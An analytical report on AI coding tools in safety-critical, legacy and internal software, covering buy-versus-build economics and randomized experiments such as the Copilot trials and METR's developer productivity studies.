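Software in aircraft, cars and medical devices must meet safety standards whether developers write it by hand or with AI tools. In aviation, American and European regulators accept DO-178C, a standard that grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where a failure would not affect safety. For the higher levels, developers must link each requirement to the code that carries it out and to the tests that check it. They must also trace the code back to the requirements, so that every part of it has a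 stated purpose.

At level A, tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Suppose a program lets the pilot reverse the engines' thrust only if the wheels are on the ground, the engines are idling and the pilot has pulled a lever. One test makes all three conditions true, and three more each make a different condition false. If an agent writes a decision with six conditions where three would do, the decision needs at least seven tests instead of four, and people also have to review the extra tests.

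DO-178C doesn't forbid AI-written code. If a tool replaces a required check, or a company relies on its output without checking it, the company must qualify the tool, which means proving that it is reliable enough for its purpose. An agent could therefore draft flight software without being qualified, as long as the company carried out all the usual checks on the result. Qualifying an agent to replace one of those checks would be difficult, because a language model can answer the same request in different ways.

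When coding is a small part of a project, AI can write a large share of the code and still save little time. Suppose developers spend 15% of a project's hours writing code and the rest on requirements, tests, reviews and evidence for the regulator. An agent that wrote all the code instantly would save at most 15% of the hours. A company with so little to gain may decide that a new tool isn't worth the trouble of approving.

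The surveys can't show how many companies have made that choice. Sonar's category of critical services may include both flight software and payment systems, and the C and C++ developers JetBrains surveyed include people who write games.

### Old business systems

Many banks, insurers and manufacturers depend on programs that are decades old. These programs often contain components that the company wrote itself, such as a method of checking a customer's identity. A new developer learns about these components from colleagues, but an AI coding agent has to find them in the code or in written instructions. If it doesn't find them, it may use a public component instead or invent one that doesn't exist.

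DesignVerse, a Romanian company that sells AI tools to large firms, tested two widely used agents on 15 private codebases from banking, aviation, defence and other industries. Constantin (2026) reports in *'Serious questions' on AI coding drift as agents miss firms' own code* that each codebase was 15 to 20 years old and had more than a million lines, mostly in Ada, C++ or COBOL. The agents used a firm's own components in 55% to 59% of tasks. DesignVerse's system, which looks up relevant code and documents before each request to its model, did so in 92%.

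The difference matters more when a change has several parts. If a change involves three such tasks, and success in one doesn't affect the others, an agent that chooses the right component 57% of the time would get all three right in about 19% of cases. An agent with a 92% success rate would get all three right in about 78%.

DesignVerse has an obvious interest in this result, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of company information because its system also used a different model. The other two agents had full access to the code but no custom rules. DesignVerse's chief executive, Andrei Manolache, said that most teams use agents this way. There is some support for that in Robbes and colleagues' finding that only 16% of the largest tenth of public projects had agent files. Even if the 92% figure is too high, the test suggests that much of the agents' trouble with old systems comes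 from missing information, which a company can supply.

There is less evidence that old code prevents companies from benefiting from AI. BCG's *State of GenAI across SDLC* (2025) surveyed about 500 technology executives that November. About 15% of organisations with code designed for cloud servers or divided into separate services reported productivity gains above 30%, compared with 8% of those with more monolithic systems, whose parts are tightly bound together.

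BCG concludes that success depends more on how a company introduces AI than on its existing technology. The survey doesn't establish this, because organisations with modern code were almost twice as likely to report large gains (15% against 8%). Company size could explain some of the difference. Among the smallest firms surveyed, with revenue of $25 million to $100 million, 15% reported large gains, compared with 8% of those with revenue above $10 billion. If small firms tend to have newer code, these results can't separate the effect of code age from that of company size. They also rest on executives' own estimates of productivity.

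Fewer than 10% of the organisations had deployed an AI tool specifically for legacy code, which is old code that a company still depends on. Developers probably used AI on such code more often than this figure suggests, since they could also use a general coding tool.

AI can help replace an old system as well as maintain it. A developer might ask an agent to explain a COBOL program, write tests for its current behaviour and then translate it into Java. The team can run both versions on the same records and compare the results. This is harder when the old program does something nobody documented, such as rounding interest in a particular way for accounts opened before 1990. If the test records contain no such account, the comparison will miss any error in translating that rule.

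Developers in Sonar's survey found AI more effective for explaining or understanding existing code than for refactoring it. Among those who used it for explaining or understanding code, 66% rated it very or extremely effective, compared with 59% for generating tests and 43% for refactoring.

A rewrite can also change the AI share of an old codebase much faster than ordinary work does. If an agent translates 2 million lines of a 10-million-line system, and the translation is the same length, the AI share rises from zero to 20%, even if people write as much code by hand that year as before.

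### Tools, checking and rules

The limits of the tools explain part of the gap, but work on the kernel suggests that they explain less of it than before. In October 2026, Torvalds posted patches for a slowdown when many processors read the same file. Several developers had tried to fix it over the years, with mixed results. Under his direction, Claude Code wrote the new code, the tests and the first draft of the documentation. The new code ran 23 times as fast in an artificial test, although Torvalds expected a far smaller gain in real use.

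Reviewers then found a race condition, a fault that appears only when two operations happen in the wrong order. Slashdot reports that they also raised concerns about how the kernel would reclaim memory, and that Torvalds handed the work to a developer who knew the problem well. One set of patches can't show how often agents make such mistakes, and experienced kernel developers make them too. In this case, the agent produced a promising solution to a difficult problem, but specialists were needed to find its faults.

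Checking the code may therefore be the larger obstacle. In Sonar's survey, 38% of developers said AI code takes more effort to review than colleagues' code, and only 48% said they always check it before committing. A start-up can accept some risk of faults if it can quickly restore the previous version of its product. Kernel maintainers can't do that for machines already running the faulty code, so they have to find more of the faults before release.

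AI could also reduce the work of checking code. Posch reports that kernel developers have secured funding to review patches with Meta's language models, and that they run several models on each patch to filter out false findings. Automated review may catch routine mistakes and leave maintainers more time for the rest of the review, but they remain legally responsible for the code.

Rules on AI-written code matter most where they concern copyright, as at OpenJDK, because better tools and faster reviews don't resolve copyright problems. Other rules mainly limit the burden on reviewers and may loosen as that burden falls. One practical reason QEMU's May proposal gave for relaxing its copyright rule was that projects accepting AI-assisted code had not run into serious legal trouble.

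AI use is growing in infrastructure software, but the gap with commercial software may not be closing, because AI use is growing there too. Agents' share of pull requests rose fivefold in the critical public projects that AI World tracks and more than doubled across GitHub as a whole, but the periods and counting methods are too different to show which kind of software is changing faster. JetBrains has published agent-written shares by programming language only once so far, so its data can't show change over time.

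## Internal tools built for a single organisation

An internal tool is software that an organisation builds for its own staff. A wholesaler might have a dashboard of late orders, a form for approving expenses, a script that copies each day's sales into the accounts, and a database of forklift inspections. Few of these tools are subject to the copyright rules and safety reviews that limit AI in infrastructure software. Most developers in Sonar's survey already used AI for non-critical internal software.

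An internal tool usually has few users, who often know the person who made it. If a dashboard of late orders fails for an hour, someone can look up the orders another way. The person who asks for the tool knows the task, so they can tell an agent what the tool should do and notice when a total looks wrong.

AI may matter most for tools that used to cost too much to build. Suppose a form would save four people half an hour a week each, or about 100 hours a year, worth $4,000. If building it took a month of a programmer's time, at $12,000, the form would take three years to pay for itself, even without maintenance. If an agent cuts the work to two days, the form costs about $1,200 and pays for itself in under four months.

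Small tools are the most common kind of in-house software. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) covers 13,338 respondents to Stack Overflow's 2026 survey who build software in-house. Of these, 77.3% build small scripts and 63% build tools for their team, while only 18.6% said they were replacing paid vendors (many gave more than one answer).

### Buying against building

Companies tend to buy standard inputs and make unusual ones themselves, because contracts are hard to write for things that are specialised or likely to change. Fortune (2026) applies this argument to AI, suggesting that companies may let staff build small tools for their own work but keep buying critical systems that differ little from one company to the next.

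The choice between buying and building also depends on costs that are easy to overlook. Malo and colleagues count the subscription, connections to other systems, administration and being tied to a vendor as costs of buying. A company that builds its own software must pay to write, check, host and maintain it and to move its data across, and must allow for the cost of failures.

Suppose a company pays $40,000 a year, or $200,000 over five years, for a program that tracks its customers. It uses only some of the features and considers building a replacement with just those. The table gives invented costs for the replacement over the same five years.

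| | Code written by hand | Code written with AI | With AI and half the maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the code | $75,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Specifying, testing and moving data | $15,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Hosting and security | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Maintenance | $120,000 | $120,000 | $60,000 |
| Total | $240,000 | $180,000 | $120,000 |
| Break-even subscription per year | $48,000 | $36,000 | $24,000 |

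The break-even subscription is the yearly price at which buying and building cost the same. With hand-written code it is $48,000, so the company should keep its $40,000 subscription. AI makes the code 80% cheaper to write, which lowers the break-even price by only 25%, to $36,000, so building becomes cheaper than subscribing. Even free code would lower the break-even price only to $33,000.

Maintenance limits how much AI coding tools can reduce the cost of internal software because it makes up so much of the total. Klotz (2026), in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, cites a common rule of thumb from before these tools that running, maintaining and eventually retiring software takes 60% to 80% of its lifetime cost. Agents can also fix bugs and do routine upkeep, so these costs should fall too, but Klotz expects a smaller reduction than for writing code. Companies also take on new costs,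 such as fees for AI models and extra checks on the code the models produce.

A small risk of a serious failure can reverse the result. If the company's own program has an extra 5% chance each year of a data leak costing $200,000, that adds an expected $10,000 a year. The break-even price then rises from $36,000 to $46,000, which makes the subscription cheaper again.

The cost of administering bought software can make building cheaper. Greenleaf Management, an American property investment firm with about 55 employees, employed one person full-time and paid an outside consultant just to look after its Salesforce customer-records system. If the company in the example spent $20,000 a year on such help and wouldn't need it for its own program, buying would cost $60,000 a year, and even building by hand would be cheaper.

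Vendors can also use AI to cut their own costs, and Klotz expects them to spend most of the savings on new features rather than lower prices. Some have also made it harder to replace only part of their software. ServiceNow, SAP and Workday now require customers' outside AI agents to use metered connections to reach data in their systems, according to PYMNTS's *SMBs Swap Pricey SaaS Contracts for AI-Built Apps*. A company that builds its own tool on top of such a system may therefore still have to pay the vendor for access.

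Klotz concludes that companies have the strongest case for building simple utilities and software that sets them apart from competitors, and that they would mostly go on buying regulated and mission-critical systems. Klotz based this on reasoning about costs and risks, not on observing what companies did.

### Companies that have replaced a subscription

The Information's *How Small Firms Use Claude to Quit Salesforce* reports that some smaller firms are replacing purchased software, while the largest companies may be in less of a hurry. Greenleaf told The Information it saves about $100,000 a year with an application that it built using Replit and Claude Code and maintains for about $300 a month. Atonom, a start-up with 45 staff, replaced a $40,000 Salesforce contract with an application it expects to run for $1,200 a year, PYMNTS reports. 李's *美国小企业掀起Salesforce“退订潮”，用AI自建软件大幅压缩成本*, a Chinese-language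 account of The Information's reporting, reports that Hank AI, which makes medical software, expects to pay about $500 a year instead of $40,000.

These running costs probably leave out staff time. Greenleaf's $3,600 a year would pay for little more than a week of work by a programmer who costs $12,000 a month. The Seattle Seawolves, a professional rugby team, had four engineers spend four months replacing its customer database and ticketing system, and cut its software spending by about $100,000. If the engineers worked full-time and each cost $12,000 a month, the replacement would have cost $192,000 to build, or nearly two years of savings.

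Warp, which makes tools for programmers, needed about two days' work to replace the product it used to publish its documentation, according to LeadDev. Forrester's *When Code Is Free, What’s Left To Sell?* describes a 70-person electronics company that is replacing all its purchased business software, including its accounts and personnel systems, with systems built by agents. The person building them never reads the code. The company saves tens of thousands of dollars a month, but it may have nobody who knows the code well enough to fix a fault that the agents can't.

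Large companies have more work to move off outside software. The drug company Sanofi wants its own AI agents to take over 80% of the work now done by ServiceNow, other software and outside contractors, saving at least $10 million a year. PYMNTS describes this as an 80% cut in Sanofi's use of ServiceNow, but the target in 李's fuller account includes the other suppliers. Sanofi's digital chief said the change had met considerable resistance within his team. Engine, a business-travel company with about 1,000 employees, has no plans to leave Salesforce and estimates that moving would take at least a year.

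### What surveys and sales figures add

The most often quoted survey on this subject comes from Retool, which sells software for building internal tools. McKeon's *The build vs. buy shift* reports that 35% of 817 respondents, surveyed in late 2025, had replaced at least some functions of a purchased SaaS product with a tool of their own. The respondents included Retool's customers, who are much more likely than other companies to build such tools, but PYMNTS reports the result as 35% of "enterprises".

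In the McKinsey survey by Tinkoff and colleagues, 32% of organisations chose to build instead of buy. That is close to Retool's 35%, but a company could have chosen to build without cancelling anything.

EY's *C-Suites Pivot from AI Adoption to Unlocking Value* (2026) reports a far higher figure from a survey of 534 senior American executives. Of those whose organisations invest in AI, 87% said they were piloting or had fully deployed programmes to build internal software with AI. EY doesn't separate pilots from full deployments, and it sells advice on managing AI. 72% of the same group said problems were slowing the work, and the main barriers included unauthorised software, regulation and security.

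Executives' plans also go further than what their companies have done. In a survey reported by CRN Asia's *CIOs signal rising tech spend and deeper shift to enterprise AI*, more than half expected to replace some commercial software with AI-generated tools. But attitudes may not have changed much. Futurum Group's *Enterprises Maintain 56% Build-In-House Preference Despite SaaS Strengths* (2026) found that 56.0% of 830 IT decision-makers preferred to build most of their applications in-house, compared with 56.6% six months earlier. That share should have risen if agents had persuaded many companies to start building their own software.

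Software companies' results show no large loss of customers. ServiceNow reported that customers renewed 97% of contracts in the first quarter of 2026, about the same as in recent quarters. This rate covers only contracts that were due to end, so it leaves out companies that built a tool instead of becoming customers. Some large companies are also asking for shorter contracts or better terms, according to 李, which would reduce a vendor's income without necessarily lowering its renewal rate.

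PYMNTS reports that total spending on business software is on course to rise 15% to $1.4 trillion in 2026. A shift among small firms might not show in a total that large. If 10,000 companies each cancelled a $40,000 contract, spending would fall by $400 million, or about 0.03%.

US investment figures also suggest a shift towards buying software. Malo and colleagues find that packaged software rose from 46.3% of software investment in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025, while software that companies built for themselves fell from 14.0% to 13.3%. The figures end before agents spread widely. They would also miss extra tools built by the same staff, because statisticians value in-house software by what developers are paid.

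Kirkpatrick argues in *The Hidden Moat* (2026) that AI can quickly produce prototypes and light workflow tools but can't replace the security controls, connections and specialist knowledge built into large SaaS products. The evidence mostly supports this view for large companies. Documented cases show that small companies using only a few features of an expensive product can already replace it, though most of the replacements are too new for their maintenance costs to be known.

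### Software made by people who are not programmers

People who can't program can now make software by "vibe coding", or describing what they want and letting AI write the code. In early 2026, two CNBC reporters with no coding experience copied a dashboard from Monday.com, a project-management product, in under an hour, according to Tech Brew's *Is it really the end of SaaS as we know it?* (2026). They said the working prototype could manage their personal lives, which is a much easier test than running a company's projects.

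*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes how a non-programmer built an app to help her and her colleagues manage school trips. She wrote a specification in Romanian, had Google's AI Studio generate the app, tested it and had its bugs corrected. The AI made significant mistakes, but she got a working app without expert help.

It is unclear how many non-developers vibe code at work. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) surveyed 162 people who vibe code, including 54 who were not software developers. Fifteen of these non-developers (27.8%) did it for work, while 64.8% did it as a hobby. Nearly half never coded any other way. The sample included equal numbers of non-developers, novices and experienced developers by design, so it can't show how common each group is.

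In Retool's survey, at least roughly 23% of the respondents who were not software engineers had used AI to build production software that their teams were using. Engineers made up only 36% of respondents, but 51% of all respondents had built such software, so even if every engineer had done so, the other 15 points came from people in other jobs. Some of them worked in data or IT and may well have known how to program. The share among office workers in general is probably much lower.

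Most of these tools took more than prompting to make. Among respondents who had put software into use, 72% used AI to write pieces of code that they fitted into larger projects, and 31% had it generate complete applications. Designers and product managers also make software that never needs to enter production. The interview study *Vibe Coding in Product Teams* (2025) lists screen flows and early product versions among the things they build.

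Little is known about how long such tools stay in use. McKeon counted software that teams were using at the time of the survey but didn't track it afterwards. Another 14% of respondents had tried to build something but hadn't got it into production. The most common obstacles were a lack of technical knowledge, lost priority or funding, and faulty AI code, each cited by 22% or 23%.

Maintenance is likely to be even harder. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), a review of 101 blog posts, videos and similar sources, found that people without development experience could build usable applications quickly but often skipped testing and couldn't debug the result. If the approval form stops working after a change to the accounts system, the person who built it may have to rely on the same AI to find the fault.

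### New tools, replaced tools and missing records

An internal tool written with AI may replace hand-written code, purchased software or nothing at all. Suppose a company's staff build 100 tools with AI in a year. Without AI, its programmers would have written 20 of them by hand, the company would have bought software in place of another 15, and nobody would have built the other 65. If the tools are all the same size, only a fifth of the AI-written code replaces hand-written code.

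Replacing a subscription with an internal tool can increase the total amount of code in use. When Atonom leaves Salesforce, Salesforce still needs its code for other customers, and Atonom has a program of its own. Salesforce's programmers would write less code only if the company lost enough customers to cut back development.

Retool's survey offers only indirect evidence of what would have happened without AI. McKeon asked 488 people why they had built tools without their IT department's oversight. About half said they could build faster than IT or that its process was too slow, so IT might eventually have supplied some of these tools. Another 10% said IT lacked the capacity, so their tools might never have been built. No survey here asked who would otherwise have written the code.

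The tools are just as difficult to count, because a tool for one company's staff usually appears in neither public repositories nor app stores. Firms such as DX and Jellyfish measure the work of engineering teams, so they would usually miss a tool that an accountant made and saved in a shared folder. GitHub's counts would miss it too, unless the accountant kept the code there.

Even the company may have no complete list of its internal tools. In Retool's survey, 60% of respondents had built something outside IT oversight in the previous year, and 25% did so often. Bills for AI services could reveal some of this activity, but only 64% of the executives in EY's survey said their organisations actively monitored AI use and had clear spending limits. Bills also can't show whether many colleagues use a tool every day or its builder soon abandoned it.

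Malo and colleagues propose a more direct test. Researchers would choose a task and set a standard for the finished tool before an agent starts work. They would then record the fees, staff time, checking, hosting and later maintenance, and compare the total with the cost of buying a tool. Repeating the test over several years would show which purchased tools companies could replace for less, and following the same companies' purchases would show whether they did.

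## Experiments on how fast developers work with AI

Whether a company should build a tool or buy one depends partly on how much time AI saves its developers. Experiments can measure that saving, whereas surveys rely on people's guesses.

Simply comparing developers who use AI with those who don't can be misleading, because developers choose whether to use it. If the keenest and most able developers adopt a tool first, their ability can look like an effect of the tool. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that social scientists who had started using coding agents on their own produced more research than those who hadn't. The agents may have helped them, or productive researchers may have been quicker to try agents.

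The bias can also understate a tool's effect. At Microsoft, newer and more junior developers were more likely to take up an early AI tool, and they may have produced less to begin with. Random assignment deals with both problems because the developers with and without the tool should then be alike, on average, in everything else.

### Autocomplete at three companies

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyzes three experiments that companies ran with GitHub Copilot in 2022 and 2023, when it offered only autocomplete.

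| | Microsoft | Accenture | Electronics manufacturer (unnamed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | September 2022 | July 2023 | Autumn 2023 |
| Developers | 1,746 | 320 | 3,054 |
| Who got access | A random half, chosen singly or by team | A random 61% | Everyone, with teams invited in random order over about six weeks |
| Encouragement | Emails | Emails, training and prompting by managers | None |
| Effect on pull requests (standard error) | +27% (13) | +18% (19) | +54% (43) |

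Many developers ignored the offer. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those invited signed up in the first two weeks, and two reminders the following February raised the figure to 42.5%. Comparing the people who signed up with everyone else would have brought back the original problem, so Cui and colleagues compared everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't. They then scaled up the difference to account for those who never used Copilot.

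In the first 29 weeks of the Microsoft experiment, developers who were offered Copilot completed 3.9% more pull requests. The published estimates imply that the offer raised the share of developers using Copilot by about 18 percentage points on average. If the whole gain came from these additional users, they completed about 22% more pull requests (3.9 ÷ 0.18). The figure in the table is higher because it gives more weight to weeks when the two groups differed most in their use of Copilot.

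Combining the three companies' results gives a 26% increase in pull requests, with a standard error of about 10 points, so the true effect could plausibly be from 6% to 46%. Microsoft, which owns GitHub and employed two of the study's six authors, accounts for nearly two-thirds of the weight in that estimate. Accenture abandoned an earlier experiment when it laid off 42% of the participants. The incomplete data suggested a 39% fall in pull requests, with a very wide margin of error. Including those data would lower the combined estimate to 21%.

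Estimates from the same data depend heavily on the method. When Cui and colleagues compared developers before and after they adopted Copilot, without relying on random assignment, the combined gain was only 6%. At Accenture, the same method gave 53%, compared with 18% from the experiment. Some of these gaps may be due to chance, but a company that relied on the before-and-after comparison could have overestimated or underestimated the gain.

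In the Microsoft experiment, recent hires seemed to gain more from AI than long-serving developers, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The result is therefore weak evidence against Daniotti and colleagues, who found the opposite in public Python code.

Developers can also raise their count of pull requests by splitting the same work into smaller pieces, though Cui and colleagues argue that the usual size of a pull request changes little within a company. Reviewers at Microsoft approved a slightly larger share of the work after developers adopted Copilot, which is mildly reassuring about quality. At Accenture, however, the success rate for compiling code fell by 17%.

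### Experienced developers on familiar projects

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, avoided the problem of counting pull requests by setting the tasks in advance. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), it recruited 16 developers and paid them $150 an hour to work on well-known open-source projects. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had contributed to them for an average of five years.

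Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split up any that would take more than two hours. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. A virtual coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for that task. If so, they could use any tool or none, and most used the Cursor editor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Otherwise they had to work without generative AI, including AI autocomplete.

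The developers recorded their screens and reported the time they spent, including any changes that reviewers asked for. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Becker and colleagues calculated:

Change in task time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

Tasks took 34% longer with AI in the raw data, but the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. After adjusting for this, Becker and colleagues found that tasks took 19% longer. According to METR (2026), the confidence interval, a range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 2% to 39%.

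Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%. Measured times were 19% longer with AI, on average. Economists outside the study had predicted a saving of 39%, and outside machine-learning specialists had predicted 38%.

Developers never did the same task both with and without AI, so they had no direct way to notice the slowdown. They were fairly good at judging which tasks would take long, but not how AI would affect the time. The screen recordings show that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made it seem faster.

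Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five: developers were too optimistic about AI, they knew their projects very well, their codebases were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. Developers accepted less than 44% of what the AI generated, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. The slowdown was greater on tasks they knew well. These explanations are tentative because each subgroup contained so few tasks.

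Developers also wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour the work was forecast to take when they could use AI. A company that measured output in lines would have recorded a large gain even though the tools were slowing its developers down.

The result applies to a narrow group of people using outdated tools. Becker and colleagues caution that even those tools could have sped up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that if effects varied between trials as much as they do in medicine and economics, other researchers repeating the trial could find anything from a 55% cut in task time to a 193% increase. The gap between the effect developers believed AI had on their speed and the measured effect is harder to dismiss as a quirk of the sample, because both figures come from the same people.

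### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, some from smaller and newer projects. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories, and METR again chose at random which tasks they could use AI on. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reports the results.

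| Trial | Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The estimates suggest that AI had begun to save time, but both later confidence intervals include no effect. METR also called the data an unreliable signal because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. A growing share of developers didn't want to do half their work without AI, even on tasks they chose themselves. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers from taking part. Of the developers it surveyed, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

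A trial can miss most of the benefit of AI if developers withhold the tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI cuts the time by 10% on 60 of them and by 70% on the other 40, an average saving of 34%. If the developer submits only the first 60, the trial will measure a saving of 10%. One participant described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

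*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) tries to estimate the size of this bias from the published data. The time saving was 6% overall, 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing, and that they resembled those with the largest savings in the trial, which raised the estimate to about 20%. This figure is more an illustration than a correction, because nobody measured the missing tasks. It could still be too low if many of them were like the one that takes 20 hours by hand.

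Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while an agent ran. METR still thinks AI was probably saving developers more time in early 2026 than in early 2025. It bases this on conversations with participants and regards the trial as only very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

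The refusals are also evidence about how much code is still written by hand. Microsoft had to end its Copilot experiment early, in April 2023, because developers in the control group wanted the tool too, though they had done their jobs without it for months. By late 2025, some experienced programmers rarely coded by hand and disliked it enough to turn down paid work on their own projects if they had to do half of it without AI.

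The refusals and withheld tasks don't show what share of their code developers wrote by hand when AI was available. METR judges that these refusals and withheld tasks involved a minority of developers and of tasks, so many people were still willing to work both with and without AI. That fits JetBrains's mid-2026 survey, in which one in five developers wrote no code by hand and nearly a quarter wrote most of theirs by hand. If developers who write no code by hand stay away from trials, researchers will increasingly be measuring those who write most of theirs by hand.

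### Experiments without a no-AI group

To address this problem, METR has considered running shorter trials with higher pay, which might persuade more people to follow the rules. It has also considered assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or none. This would remove the reason to withhold particular tasks, but more people would probably refuse to join, and the trial would need more participants to detect the same effect.

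A third option is to give everyone AI and vary which model they get. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. They all had to speed up the same script for fine-tuning (giving an AI model further training). They had eight hours of working time, not counting time when the AI worked alone.

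In the pilot, people with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. Nobody had to work without AI, and nobody could withhold a task. However, the pilot compares only the two models with each other. If Opus 4.6 had made people 1.5 times as fast as working without AI, Fable 5 would make them 2.7 times as fast, but the pilot didn't measure that first speedup. Speeding up a script also gives an agent a clear number to improve, which much production work doesn't.

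*We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on LessWrong, proposes that researchers estimate how long a task would take a person without AI, then time people doing it with the latest agent. For example, they might estimate 80 hours for a basic JavaScript interpreter (a program that runs JavaScript code). Testing a new model on 50 tasks of about an hour each would cost around $10,000. Any error in the estimate would distort the result by the same factor. If the interpreter would really take 40 hours without AI, the reported speed-up would be twice the true one.

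Measured speed also depends on how researchers decide that a task is finished. METR's *Notes* report that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the agent-written changes that passed the automatic tests in a widely used benchmark. An experiment that stopped timing when the tests passed would omit the time needed to make such changes acceptable.

### How much faster developers say they are

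Between February and April 2026, METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, of whom 87 were software engineers and many of the rest were researchers or students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked respondents about the value of their work, the median answer was 1.4 to 2 times as much with AI, depending on the question's wording.

The two can differ because AI changes which tasks people take on. In *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026), METR distinguishes gains on old tasks, gains on new tasks and gains in value. Suppose a developer works 40 hours a week. She spends 38 of them on her usual work, which she does 1.2 times as fast with AI, and two having an agent build dashboards that would have taken 40 hours by hand. Without AI, all this work would have taken about 86 hours, so she can truthfully say she is more than twice as fast. But if the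 dashboards are worth no more than two hours of her usual work, the value of her week has risen by only about a fifth.

Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap between developers' estimates and the measured results. Seven respondents put their gain at ten times or more on at least two of the questions about value. METR could check the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

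Working three times as fast means taking 67% less time, far more than either group saved in the second trial. The survey covered different people and newer tools, and the trial probably missed the developers who gain most, so the difference doesn't show whether or how much respondents exaggerated. They also recalled a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, when participants in METR's first trial were taking longer with AI but believed it was saving them time.

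### From a task to a firm's output

The trials show that AI's effect on task time depends heavily on the tool, the task and the developer, and that developers can badly misjudge their own speed. The trials don't reliably show how much the agents in use at the end of 2026 speed up or slow down developers compared with working by hand.

Even a precise measure of time saved per task wouldn't show how much a firm's output changes. If developers spend 40% of their week on tasks like those in the trials, an 18% saving on those tasks frees about 7% of the week. The firm may use that time for more software, better testing or meetings. Output is even harder to estimate from task time when developers run several agents at once. For example, a developer might need six hours to do three two-hour tasks by hand, one after another. With agents working on all three at once, each task might take three hours,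 which is 50% longer, but the developer would finish all three in half the time.

A task trial also leaves out other people's work. METR counted the time developers spent on their own changes, including revisions after review, but not the time their reviewers spent. If AI saves a developer 30 minutes but adds 20 minutes of work for a reviewer, the firm saves only 10 minutes.

Experiments that follow each developer's whole output, as at Microsoft and Accenture, come closer to measuring what a firm wants to know, but code reviews can distort their results too. If developers with AI send more pull requests to colleagues in the control group, those colleagues have less time for their own work, and the gap between the groups overstates the firm's gain. Assigning whole teams to work with or without AI reduces this problem if people mostly review code within their own team.

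More work at one stage also doesn't guarantee more at the end. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but Kwa (2026) points out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research. In a more direct test, Anthropic gave Claude Code to 400 randomly chosen social scientists who hadn't yet adopted a coding agent. After six months, they had started 14% more projects than the control group but hadn't submitted or posted more papers. Papers can take years, so some of the extra projects may still produce them.

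## How much of the extra code becomes released software

Software developers, like the social scientists in Anthropic's trial, can start more work without finishing more. Two large studies, one on GitHub and one inside companies, have traced what happens to the extra code that AI tools produce. Both estimate pass-through, the share of a gain at one stage of production that carries over to the next.

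### From lines to releases on GitHub

Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers, pairing each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer who never did. The second developer had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier. They used the earlier year because a developer from the same year might have been using AI without leaving a trace.

The table shows how much adopters' activity had risen 21 to 30 weeks after they took up each kind of tool, beyond any change among their partners. The last column gives the sum of the three rises as a multiple of the earlier level.

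| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | None (agents can't issue releases) | 1.3 times |

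The autocomplete results come from developers who adopted Copilot in 2022, and the agent results come from developers who adopted agents in 2025, so the combined figures don't describe any single group that the study followed.

The percentages are also averages across developers, so people who used to write little have a large effect on them. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, the average rise is 55%, but together they make only 11% more commits. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active quarter. Weighting each quarter by its usual number of commits suggests that the three tools together would roughly double total commits rather than multiply them by 2.8.

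Lines of code are the least reliable measure in the table. Agents tend to write longer code for the same job, which may explain part of the steep drop from lines to commits. It can't explain the drop from pull requests to releases. Developers might have contributed to that drop by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, but their commits didn't get shorter after they adopted AI.

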